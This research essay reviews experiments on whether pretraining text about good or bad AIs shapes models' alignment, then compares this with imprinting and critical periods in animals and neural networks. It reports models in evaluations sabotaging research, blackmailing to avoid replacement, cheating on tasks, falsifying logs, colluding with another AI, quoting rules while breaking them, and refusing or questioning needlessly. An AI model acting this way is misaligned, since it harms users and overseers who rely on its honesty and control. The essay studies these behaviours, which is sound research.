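If meaningless brackets can give a model a bias towards certain sentence structures, text about AI might give it a bias towards certain values. The pretraining data of large models already contains a lot of text about AI, including novels about machines that turn on their makers and research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. Some researchers worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model learns from such text that AIs behave badly and then behaves badly itself.

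### From description to behaviour

To continue a story in which engineers are about to shut down an AI, a base model needs some estimate of what AIs do in such stories. If the assistant built from that model later faces a situation that post-training never covered, the estimate learned in pretraining could determine what it does.

The idea can be written as a weighted average over the kinds of AI character the model has read about:

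P(resist | scene) = Σₖ P(k | scene) × P(resist | k)

Here k is a kind of character. Suppose there are only two kinds: obedient machines, which resist shutdown 5% of the time, and rebellious machines, which resist 90% of the time. If the model gives the rebellious kind a probability of 40%, it predicts resistance with probability 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 39%. If a developer adds enough stories about obedient machines to lower the probability of the rebellious kind to 10%, the predicted probability of resistance falls to 13.5%.

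Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a sign of this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In a test that gave the model a chance to sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. In terms of the formula, the name "Claude" gives more weight to the character Anthropic had trained. Anthropic's safety training then consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. Kutasov and colleagues think that when the model had to act as an agent, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

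According to AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment in 2025 in which they trained one copy of Claude on invented articles reporting that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks, and another on invented articles reporting that it never does. The first copy cheated more on a difficult task, but every kind of further training that addressed the model's behaviour removed most of the difference.

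Neither result shows that ordinary web text makes models misbehave. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the question, told Transformer for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the problem is still "pretty hypothetical", though the mechanism is probably real. Turner also pointed out that much of the misbehaviour seen in models closely matches earlier predictions on the web. The models could have learned from the predictions, or the predictions could have been good. To find out which, researchers need to compare models whose training data differs only in what it says about AI.

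### Four pretraining mixtures

Tice and colleagues trained four such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed text about AI in general and about hostile non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. This was about 9% of the pretraining text, and they replaced it with repeats of the rest. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents AIs behaved well, and in the other's they behaved badly. The documents included news articles, lecture transcripts and film summaries, and each described what an AI chose to do in a high-stakes situation and why it avoided the alternative.

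Each model answered the two-option questions described earlier, only some of which the documents covered. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before and after identical post-training.

| Pretraining text | Covered, before | Uncovered, before | Covered, after | Uncovered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
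| Ordinary plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Ordinary plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had learned too little about high-stakes situations to recognize what was wrong with the bad option, whereas the good documents often showed an AI considering that option and rejecting it. Doing both brought the rate on covered questions down to 4% before post-training.

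The 45% and 51% figures are both hard to tell from guessing. The researchers asked every question in both orders, so a model that guesses or always picks the first option would score 50%. The ordinary model, which scored 45%, also had the strongest tendency of the four to favour one position. It may have had no clear expectation about AIs at all, in which case calling it 45% misaligned makes it sound worse than it was. The 9% is far below what guessing would produce, so the evidence for self-fulfilling alignment is much stronger than the evidence for its opposite.

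Post-training narrowed the differences but left a clear gap between the ordinary model and the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. An instruction to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" lowered their rates to 34% and 9%, respectively. Without that instruction, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs got slightly worse during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples, which mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or toxic material and had little to do with AIs seeking power.

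The result is less striking when compared with models from other developers. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained without these documents but had much more training overall, chose the misaligned action on 15% of covered questions and 11% of uncovered ones. So the documents helped a lightly trained model do about as well as a more thoroughly trained one. The experiment doesn't show how much they would have helped Olmo 3.

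### Which documents worked, and what they cost

Stories about admirable AIs had much less effect than the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues rewrote old novels to include a kindly machine, such as a loyal AI companion for Huckleberry Finn, and added them during midtraining. Most of the text in these novels was plot and scenery, and the AI was often a minor character. The targeted documents also resembled the test questions, which may be the main reason they worked better.

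Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Anthropic's constitution, and its misalignment fell significantly on tests that didn't resemble the stories. Their later stories described a character's reasoning and emotions at length, for instance while it set boundaries in a hard conversation. Their models were also more capable than Tice's, so the difference in results could come from the stories or from the models' greater capability.

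Pretraining on good documents didn't protect Tice's models against emergent misalignment, whereas monkeys that first watched a calm companion with snakes were later harder to frighten.

The documents also came with a small loss of ability. After post-training, the ordinary model averaged 49% across seven standard tests, while the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs averaged 45%. Most of the loss came from two tests, one of elementary science and one of everyday physical reasoning, with a drop of 11 points on each. The model trained throughout on documents about badly behaved AIs averaged 46%, so the cause is probably the added text in general rather than its focus on good behaviour. Some of the difference may be chance, because training each model took about 20,000 hours of processor time and the researchers trained only one per mixture.

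### Why bad examples ended up helping

The model trained on extra text about misaligned AIs overtook the ordinary model during post-training. Its rate on covered questions fell by 24 points, while the ordinary model's fell by 10.

Tice and colleagues' explanation is that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to correct. They draw on earlier research in which some toxic text in pretraining made models safer in the end, because the models learned to recognise toxicity. The misaligned documents may have made the starting expectation worse but the later training more effective.

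But the same kind of documents had the opposite effect when they were introduced late in training. Tice and colleagues trained more models with the documents included only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. The table gives the results for covered questions.

| When the model read the documents | Aligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after |
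|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| Final billion tokens only | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

Models given the bad documents late scored 67% and 74%, worse than the ordinary model, which scored 35% after post-training. These rates are also well above guessing, so they are better evidence of self-fulfilling misalignment than the original 51%. If just knowing about bad behaviour made post-training more effective, the late documents should have helped too. Perhaps the model needs more time to learn what bad behaviour looks like, or more examples. The experiment changed both, since the late models had less time with these documents and read only about a tenth as many tokens of them.

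Early in midtraining, before post-training began, the misalignment rate of the model trained on bad documents throughout dropped sharply, even though the share of bad documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for the drop. The result comes from a single run, so it is a poor reason to add bad examples on purpose.

Adding good documents late in training kept much of the benefit with a document set about a tenth of the size. A developer can try this on an existing model without repeating months of pretraining.

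### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI reported a test of late documents on a model similar to its o4-mini. Its researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of Tice's documents about aligned AIs, about 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on the same amount of text about misaligned AIs, and skipped this step for a third. They then trained all three to reason on mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks, mostly with reinforcement learning. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the documents' effect.

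The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice's own questions, and the difference was smaller on the uncovered questions. All three chose the aligned action much more often than Tice's models had, which left less room for improvement.

The models did not keep this order in more realistic conversations. One test used real ChatGPT conversations that tended to draw deceptive answers, and another checked whether the model followed OpenAI's Model Spec. On most of these tests, the model that had read about good AIs and the one that had read about bad AIs scored about the same. The "good" model was less willing to blackmail someone to avoid replacement, but the "bad" model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both did at least as well as the model that had read neither set of documents. The OpenAI researchers think the documents may have helped by making the topic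 of alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

The documents made no clear difference in tasks where the models acted as agents. Some tasks gave a model coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, and others tested whether it would falsify a log or collude with another AI. The "good" model ranked first on some tasks and last on one, and the three averages didn't differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning changed behaviour more than the documents did.

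### Why the studies disagree

Kutasov and colleagues got a much better result from documents used late in training. They trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about good AIs, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The models trained on these documents kept their advantage through further reinforcement learning.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
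|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 or their base models |
| Documents | AIs choosing well or badly in set situations | The same | Anthropic's constitution, and stories |
| Later training | Chats and preference pairs, some on safety | Reasoning tasks, none on safety | Chats, then reinforcement learning on avoiding harm |
| Main test | Two-option questions | The same questions, conversations and agent tasks | Blackmail and similar agent tasks |
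| Lasting benefit | Yes | Only on the questions | Yes |

Tice and OpenAI disagree less than they seem to. Both found an effect on the two-option questions, and Tice's models were too weak to attempt agent tasks. OpenAI's result mainly shows that good scores on those questions don't predict good behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's, because both used capable models and tested them as agents.

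Timing alone can't explain the difference, since Kutasov's documents also came after pretraining. The documents' content may matter, since Tice's mostly report what an AI did in one situation, while Anthropic's describe a whole character and the reasons behind its choices. The amount of text may matter too. The OpenAI researchers say 340 million tokens might have been too few for their model.

The later training seems to me the most likely cause, but the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of conduct the documents described. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, which did not encourage the model to use what it had learned from the documents.

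In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments, written to follow a constitution, into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. The comments made the model choose better in unfamiliar moral dilemmas if the answers used in post-training expressed the same character, but the benefit disappeared after post-training on ordinary answers. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the comments from the start took the risky option about 19 points less often than one trained on them only at the end. In a smaller model, the difference was 4 points.

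The training method can also matter when the training data fit more than one rule. Baines and colleagues invented a task in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter, which gives work to the qualified crews that have had the fewest voyages. The researchers then trained models on cases where the charter and the lowest price favored the same crew, and tested them on cases where the two conflicted. The documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 points when the model learned by copying example answers, but by only 8 when it learned by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In the latter case, the model usually chose the cheaper crew. Price may have been the easier rule to find by trial and error.

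Even similar models can respond differently to the same training method. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from both the Tice and OpenAI studies, used documents to limit the damage from bad training data. The documents described AIs that may misbehave for research in a special mode, marked by an invented word, but behave well everywhere else. The team then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a prompt saying that it was in this mode.

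In a 120-billion-parameter model, this worked fairly well. Outside the special mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same prompts but not the documents. But the benefit didn't carry over reliably to models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Prompts resembling those used in the fine-tuning could also bring back the bad behaviour, even without the invented word. A simpler method, telling the model during fine-tuning that it was an assistant that gives harmful advice, worked at least as well.

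### Knowing a value without acting on it

Google DeepMind wrote a list of good traits for its Gemini 3 Flash model and tried to teach them in two ways, with documents describing a Gemini that has the traits and with example conversations that show them. To test whether a model knew the traits, the researchers asked it questions such as what principles should guide an AI's dealings with people, and scored how well its answers matched the list. The documents taught this knowledge much better than the conversations did. The first models trained on documents could name the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

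Baines and colleagues saw the same gap in their shipping task. A few contradictory examples made a model stop following the charter, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as well as before. After reinforcement learning with written reasoning, a model sometimes quoted the charter while it worked and then picked the cheaper crew anyway. A developer who asked such a model about its values would learn little about what it would do.

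A model's knowledge of the constitution still gives some indication of how it will behave. In Kutasov's experiments, models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. Those models had read varying amounts of text, so reading more might have improved both their recall and their behavior.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning a model on some rules makes it follow others that appear only in the documents. Their charter had seven clauses, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five. The largest model followed the other two in 53% of cases if it had read the documents, and in 19% if it hadn't. For a smaller model, reading the documents raised the rate from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents contained plain descriptions of the two clauses instead of worked examples. In another experiment, with an invented version of the programming language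 Python, fine-tuning on four rules made models worse at following four others they had only read about. Fine-tuning on part of a documented value thus seems to strengthen the rest only partially, and sometimes it weakens it.

Google DeepMind's team also spent many weeks working on its documents without a good result, and often found that training on them had badly damaged the model's abilities. Starting from a pretrained model seemed to help, because a model that had already learned to chat could lose that skill while training on documents. Damage can also be mistaken for good behaviour, since a model that doesn't carry out a harmful action might have forgotten how to use its tools rather than refused.

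The researchers also trained the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, but it began asking all the time, even in answer to "What is 1+1?" Each training example was reasonable, but the set contained too few clear questions with direct answers, so it fitted "always ask" about as well as "ask when the request is unclear", and the model learned the simpler rule. The cheese preferences were ambiguous in the same way, but the researchers had left that ambiguity in on purpose.

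### Concern for animals

Most of these experiments tried to instil values that developers already train for, which makes it hard to tell what the documents added. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose concern for animals partly because ordinary training rarely covers it. They generated about 3,000 documents, many of them reports from named institutions, that linked being a helpful and honest AI with empathy for animals. The documents presented attention to animal welfare as part of competent work, without stating what the model ought to do.

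Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B assistant on the documents and another on questions about animals paired with compassionate answers. They tested both on 26 new questions about farming, city planning and other subjects. Another model judged the answers on, for instance, whether they considered the animals' interests. They then trained both copies on ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals.

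| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 40% |
| 2,500 | 48% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 52% | 52% |

The copy trained on documents had lost its large lead after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. The comparison was not quite fair, because that copy learned from about 5.1 million tokens and the copy trained on answers from only 0.19 million. The final tie does not show that the model had stopped caring about animals, since both copies had been trained in compassion. The score of the copy trained on answers rose during the unrelated training, so the score evidently also depends on general skill at answering questions.

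Another comparison suggests that training on documents about animals had some lasting effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained another model on documents about urban density, a subject with no obvious link to compassion. The model trained on the animal documents scored higher on a separate set of 15 questions that included compassion towards people, even though those documents never mentioned people. This difference remained after ordinary instruction training. If it holds up on a larger test, the model learned something broader than a habit of mentioning animals.

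Tice's effects survived far more post-training than this. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training is responsible, since they added documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice started with base models. But when they started from a base model in another experiment, ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced its concern for animals. The amount of text may also be a reason, since Tice's late models were trained on about 500 million tokens of documents, roughly 100 times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used.

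### How much stories about AI matter

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes an AI that secretly works against its developers. Tice's test question about an AI designing its successor came from this scenario. Critics have told the group that publishing such stories could help make them come true.

AI Futures Project replies that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude doesn't behave like the Terminator, and it seems to care more about animals than most people who write on the internet do. The group also expects post-training to take up a growing share of computing power and therefore to have a growing influence on values, though it admits that this last step is an intuition.

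The evidence mostly supports the group's view of ordinary web text. Filtering out nearly everything about AI made a sizeable difference to Tice's base model, but after fairly light post-training the gap on covered questions was only four points (35% against 31%), or ten points (41% against 31%) when the prompt described the model as an AI assistant. OpenAI's documents were far more concentrated than anything on the web, yet they had no clear effect on agent tasks after reinforcement learning.

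But the group's general claim about pretraining goes too far. Documents about good AIs left a gap of more than 20 points in Tice's models after post-training. In Anthropic's models, such documents reduced blackmail, and the advantage lasted through further training. Chosen text can therefore set a lasting bias, at least when later training supports the same values. When later training is unrelated or contradictory, the bias may survive only in what the model says about itself or in its answers to questions that closely resemble the documents.

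A developer can also add far more text to pretraining than a worried novelist can. Tice and colleagues used about 5 billion tokens of documents in pretraining, equivalent to 500,000 essays of 10,000 tokens each. One more story about a treacherous machine will make almost no difference, but a developer can have other models write that many essays.

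## Imprinting and the order of training stages

The effect of documents about well-behaved AIs can depend on whether a model is trained on them throughout pretraining or only near the end. Animals also learn some things better at some times than at others. The best-known example is filial imprinting, in which a young animal learns to recognise its parent soon after birth or hatching and then stays close to it. *Filial Imprinting* explains that being alone is dangerous for young animals, and that those that can already walk, such as chicks and ducklings, avoid the danger by following a protective adult.

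### Lorenz's geese and the sensitive period

The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz made imprinting famous. Geese hatched in an incubator became attached to the first moving thing they saw in their first 36 hours. According to *Attraction to Motion* (2005), this was sometimes Lorenz's boots. He called the time when this attachment could form the critical period. He also thought that nothing could later correct what the bird had learned, and *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* still uses "imprinting" only for learning that can't be corrected.

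Later researchers still accepted that imprinting has an early window, but not that it shuts at a fixed age. Domestic chicks usually imprint within 24 to 48 hours of hatching, but *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* reports that the window stays open for a few more days if a chick meets nothing suitable in that time. Imprinting seems to be self-terminating, in that learning about one object helps to end the readiness to learn about others. One plausible reason is that once a chick follows something, it spends little time near anything else. Biologists now usually call this kind of window a sensitive period, a stretch of development in which an experience has a larger or more lasting effect than at other times.

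Hormones also affect imprinting. *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* describes how the level of the thyroid hormone T3 in a chick's brain starts to rise on the 15th day in the egg and peaks just before hatching. It rises again when the chick sees an object and begins to imprint on it. If experimenters stop the hormone from entering the brain, the chick doesn't imprint. So a biological schedule helps start the period when a chick can imprint, but experience during that period matters too.

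Some of that experience comes before hatching. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* notes that ducklings can learn to prefer their own species' maternal call only if they heard the calls of duck embryos while still in the egg.

### What chicks prefer and what they learn

A chick follows its mother both because it already likes things that look like hens and because it has learned what this particular hen looks like. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) describes a theory with a separate system for each process. CONSPEC holds general information about what parents and companions look like, and CONLERN learns the features of particular individuals.

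*Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* tested the unlearned preference in three breeds of chick at the start of their visual experience. Each chick was placed in a running wheel and could head towards a stuffed hen or one with its parts rearranged. In the first five minutes, the chicks clearly preferred the intact hen (p < 0.001), and the breeds didn't differ significantly (p = 0.24). Over the whole test the breeds did differ, and two of the three seemed to have no preference, so an experimenter who looked only at the total would have concluded that those two lacked the predisposition.

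Chicks also prefer things that move like animals. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, chicks hatched and kept in darkness preferred to approach points of light that moved like the joints of a walking animal, even when the animal was a cat. The preference is therefore only a rough guide to which animal to follow, but in nature the first animal to walk past a chick is usually its mother.

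According to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, a chick can learn to prefer a conspicuous object, such as a plastic cylinder, after looking at it for only 15 minutes. The learned preference is stronger for objects that chicks approach without training. The unlearned bias therefore makes some preferences easier to learn than others, without fixing what a chick learns. The unlearned bias also varies genetically. Versace (2015), in *Experimental evolution, behavior and genetics*, cites selection studies on how readily chicks imprint and on which colours quail imprint on, similar to the experiments that changed learning biases in flies.

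The two processes also affect each other. In *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018) trained chicks with a rotating red toy. They tested what the chicks had learned by offering a choice between the red toy and a yellow one, and tested the unlearned preference with a choice between lights moving like a walking chick and lights moving in a straight line. Imprinting on an object can bring out the preference for animal motion even if the object doesn't move like an animal, though only in the first few days. Experience can therefore strengthen a bias without including any examples of what the bias favors.

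### Courting the wrong species

Early learning can also affect which mate an animal later chooses, an effect biologists call sexual imprinting. *The coevolution of sexual imprinting by males and females* reports it in more than 100 bird species. The young bird usually learns from its parents, so it comes to prefer mates of its own species.

The preference can go wrong if the parents are of another species. The ethologist Klaus Immelmann studied young zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches. As adults they sought Bengalese mates, even though they had shared the nest with zebra finch siblings and had seen adult zebra finches. *In humans, only attractive females fulfil their sexually imprinted preferences* recounts Immelmann's explanation that sexual imprinting requires a very strong attachment of the kind that parental care creates.

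An animal can learn one thing correctly and another incorrectly from the same upbringing. A male mallard raised with mallard siblings by greylag goose foster parents will flock with mallards but court geese, because he learns whom to flock with from his siblings and whom to court from his foster mother.

Such errors may be less common in the wild than these cases suggest. *Interspecific forced copulations generate most hybrids in broadly sympatric ducks* points out that most ducks in temperate regions grow up without their father. A female duckling in a foster family therefore has no male of the foster species to imprint on.

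People have also used imprinting deliberately. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* describes young whooping cranes that imprinted on keepers in costume. The keepers then wore the same costumes to fly an ultralight aircraft, which the cranes followed on their first migration.

### Critical periods in neural networks

Artificial networks can also suffer lasting harm from early experience. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a cataract in infancy, which can permanently reduce vision if surgeons remove it too late. They trained a network to classify small photographs, which they blurred for the first part of training. They then trained it on clear photographs for another 160 epochs (passes through the data), the same number they used for a network that saw only clear photographs.

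If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error was as much as three times higher. In another test, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm around epoch 30 and little or none later.

Networks recovered fully from early training on photographs that were upside down or had shuffled labels. Pure noise did less harm than blur, perhaps because a network learns nothing from noise but learns from blurred photographs to ignore fine detail. The training schedule can't fully explain the lasting damage from blur. Developers often make smaller changes to the weights as training goes on, which might have made early learning harder to undo, but the damage also appeared when the researchers kept the size of the changes constant.

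Two later papers traced the effect to the structure of the network and its data. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), a network received two inputs, one of them blurred at first. After a short period of blurring, its units responded only to the input that had been clear from the start, and the lasting damage was worse in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the effect in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically.

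The results for language are different. People generally find a second language harder to learn after early childhood, and adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language completely. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of languages, such as German and English, and varied when the second one began. With equal exposure, models learned the second language as well or better when it came after the first than when they learned both together. They also forgot the first language once training on it stopped. The human pattern appeared only when the researchers added a penalty that made the weights harder to change. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) likewise found no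 clear critical period in models that learned from speech.

These results may be compatible, because a network trained on blurred images misses the fine detail its later processing depends on, while a model trained on German learns much that also helps with English.

### Traces of a forgotten language

A model can also forget what it learned and still keep a bias from it. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to simulate what happens to children who lose their first language after adoption into another country.

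After a switch from German to French, the model's accuracy at recognizing German fell to 25.9%, almost the same as its 25.4% on scrambled audio. Its French became as good as that of a model trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7%). Although the German seemed lost by these measures, models with early exposure to a language relearned it 14% faster than models without that exposure learned it.

The traces were mostly in the earliest layers of the network, which process basic features of sound. When Plantinga and colleagues replaced those layers with layers from a model that had not switched languages, at least a large part of the advantage disappeared. Changing the early layers might disrupt everything that later layers build on them, so training may tend to change them little. The traces were strongest after about 5,000 to 6,700 steps of early training and then began to weaken slowly.

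Early training can also interfere with later learning. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, call this primacy bias. They trained language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, then mostly on English. These models predicted English less well than models that had started with English. But the models that started with English trained on it in both halves, so some of their advantage may come from the extra English. Harwani and Zheng reply that each half was mostly long enough for learning to level off.

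In the simpler experiments with images, the harm shrank sharply as the networks grew, apparently because larger networks could use different units for the new task. Mixing some English into training from the start also improved the language models' final English. Primacy bias is therefore partly due to limited capacity, and a little early exposure to later material can reduce it.

### The last 500 million tokens of pretraining

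A forgotten language can be faster to relearn, so two models that behave alike might also respond differently to further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro tested this in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), using refusals of harmful requests. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source: ordinary web text, web text filtered in a different way, discussions of how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers.

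All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing. Afterwards, they refused harmful requests at similar rates. The copy that had ended on web text refused 89.5%, and the one that had ended on safety text refused 88.2%.

The difference appeared in the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on examples that rewarded helpfulness. Both copies refused less often afterwards, but the safety copy's refusal rate fell less. The same pattern appeared after reinforcement learning on arithmetic, which both copies learned equally well, and in a second model, Pythia. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell.

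| Later training | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| DPO, Pythia model | 25.3 | 10.5 |

Protection depended on the content of the final text. Discussions of how AI should behave gave no consistent protection, although they contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did. Educational text helped on some tests, while mathematics and the other web text gave no protection.

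To test whether order also mattered, Lu and colleagues gave two more copies of the model the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. The copy that read the safety text last lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on three tests of harmful requests. The other lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, about as much as models that had read only web text. Reading another 500 million tokens of web text after the safety text had removed most of the benefit.

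The effect also faded in models that had already been trained on more text. The protection was 9.1 points for the model trained on 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point result varied so much between repeats that the true effect could easily be zero. The protection likely faded because 500 million tokens of safety text is 1% of the first model's earlier training text and only about 0.01% of the last one's. In the first model, 5 million tokens of safety text, also about 0.01%, had almost no effect, while 50 million had a clear one. A model trained on several trillion tokens might therefore need tens of billions of tokens of safety text for a similar result, though nobody tested this.

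The safety copy mainly kept a habit of refusing, which doesn't clearly show that it had better values. It also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The repeated runs began at fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training on the last 500 million tokens.

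### When safety text should start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety text was introduced instead of when it stopped. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. The safety text included examples of refusals and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger. One model got this text from the start of training, another after 20% of training and a third after 60%. Until then, the models trained only on harmless text. A fourth model trained only on harmless text throughout.

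When the models generated text in the usual way, those first trained on safety text 20% or 60% of the way through training were often the safest. The model trained without any safety text was the least safe before post-training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. But a generation method that discards continuations the model associates with a "harmful" label worked best when the model had seen such labels from the beginning, presumably because it had more time to learn what they meant.

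Models that started training on safety text earlier also trained on more of it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from amount. But more safety text did not consistently give better results, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues. The three models trained on safety text all received it until the end of pretraining, so they finished with the same kind of material. Starting with it as well added little under ordinary generation.

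### How hard it is to change a first opinion

The order of training also matters within post-training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They built 11 sets of training data, in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They then trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), either alone or followed by DPO, the reinforcement learning method GRPO, or both.

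The models usually exaggerated whatever imbalance the data contained. After SFT alone, their answers to questions the training data covered were on average 13 to 17 points further from an even split than the data were. Part of this comes from counting only the model's most probable answer, which treats an answer with a 60% probability as if the model chose it every time. With the full probabilities, the exaggeration was smaller but still there. On questions the data didn't cover, the models leaned in the same direction but mostly less than the data did, so what they learned was only partly a general value.

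Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences. They took 11 versions of Llama, whose answers ranged from completely Republican to almost completely Democratic, and retrained each on every mixture. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought all 11 to an even split. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they started, and the most extreme versions needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers.

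The training objectives explain much of this. Suppose a share q of the examples favours answer a and the rest favour answer b. If training ran until nothing more changed, the two methods would give:

SFT: P(a) = q

DPO: P(a) / P(b) = [P₀(a) / P₀(b)] × [q / (1 − q)]^(1/λ)

P₀ is the model's probability before this stage, and λ sets how strongly DPO holds the model to its starting point. The starting probabilities don't appear in the first line, so SFT ends at the mixture in the data wherever the model started. In the second line, balanced data make q / (1 − q) equal to 1, so the odds don't change. If a model favours b by 99 to 1 and λ is 0.1, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments, a and b become equally likely when q is about 0.61. Real training stops before reaching these endpoints, so the equations are only a guide to the pattern.

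GRPO has a different problem, because it learns from differences in score between a model's answers, and a strongly Republican model may give the Republican answer almost every time. When GRPO came after both SFT and DPO, 4 of the 11 versions of Llama, 5 versions of Qwen3 and 8 of Olmo 2 could not reach an even split with any mixture. But these models had learned the original preference in two stages instead of one, which probably made it harder to remove.

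### Preferences that agree with the first stage

Two models can give the same answers even if they first learned different things. Liu and colleagues tested how easily the answers of such models could be changed. They told a model to ignore the question and give the other group's answer, scaled down the weight changes from its last stage of training, or fine-tuned it on the other group's answers. The table shows how often Llama models switched to the other group's answer after two stages of training.

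| Preference after first stage → last stage | Told to switch | Last stage scaled down | Fine-tuned to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic → Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican → Republican | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Neutral → Democratic | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Neutral → Republican | 10% | 11% | 36% |
| Republican → Democratic | 2% | 59% | 37% |
| Democratic → Republican | 6% | 48% | 35% |

Preferences that agreed with the first stage were the most stable when the researchers changed the weights. In the middle column, the difference may look larger than it is, because undoing the last stage brings back whatever came before. Fine-tuning is a fairer test, and it produced a modest gap after two stages and a much larger one after three. After three stages, it changed 25 to 28% of answers in models that had kept their first preference, compared with 62 to 83% in models that had reversed it.

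Instructions gave a different result. Models that had reversed their first preference resisted instructions about as well as models that had kept it. Models that had started out neutral were usually the easiest to sway, so having a clear initial preference seemed to matter more than which preference it was.

### What closes the window in a model

A chick's readiness to imprint depends partly on a hormone that rises before hatching. A language model has no similar timing mechanism unless a developer adds one, as Constantinescu and colleagues did with their penalty. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning overrode even an extreme preference.

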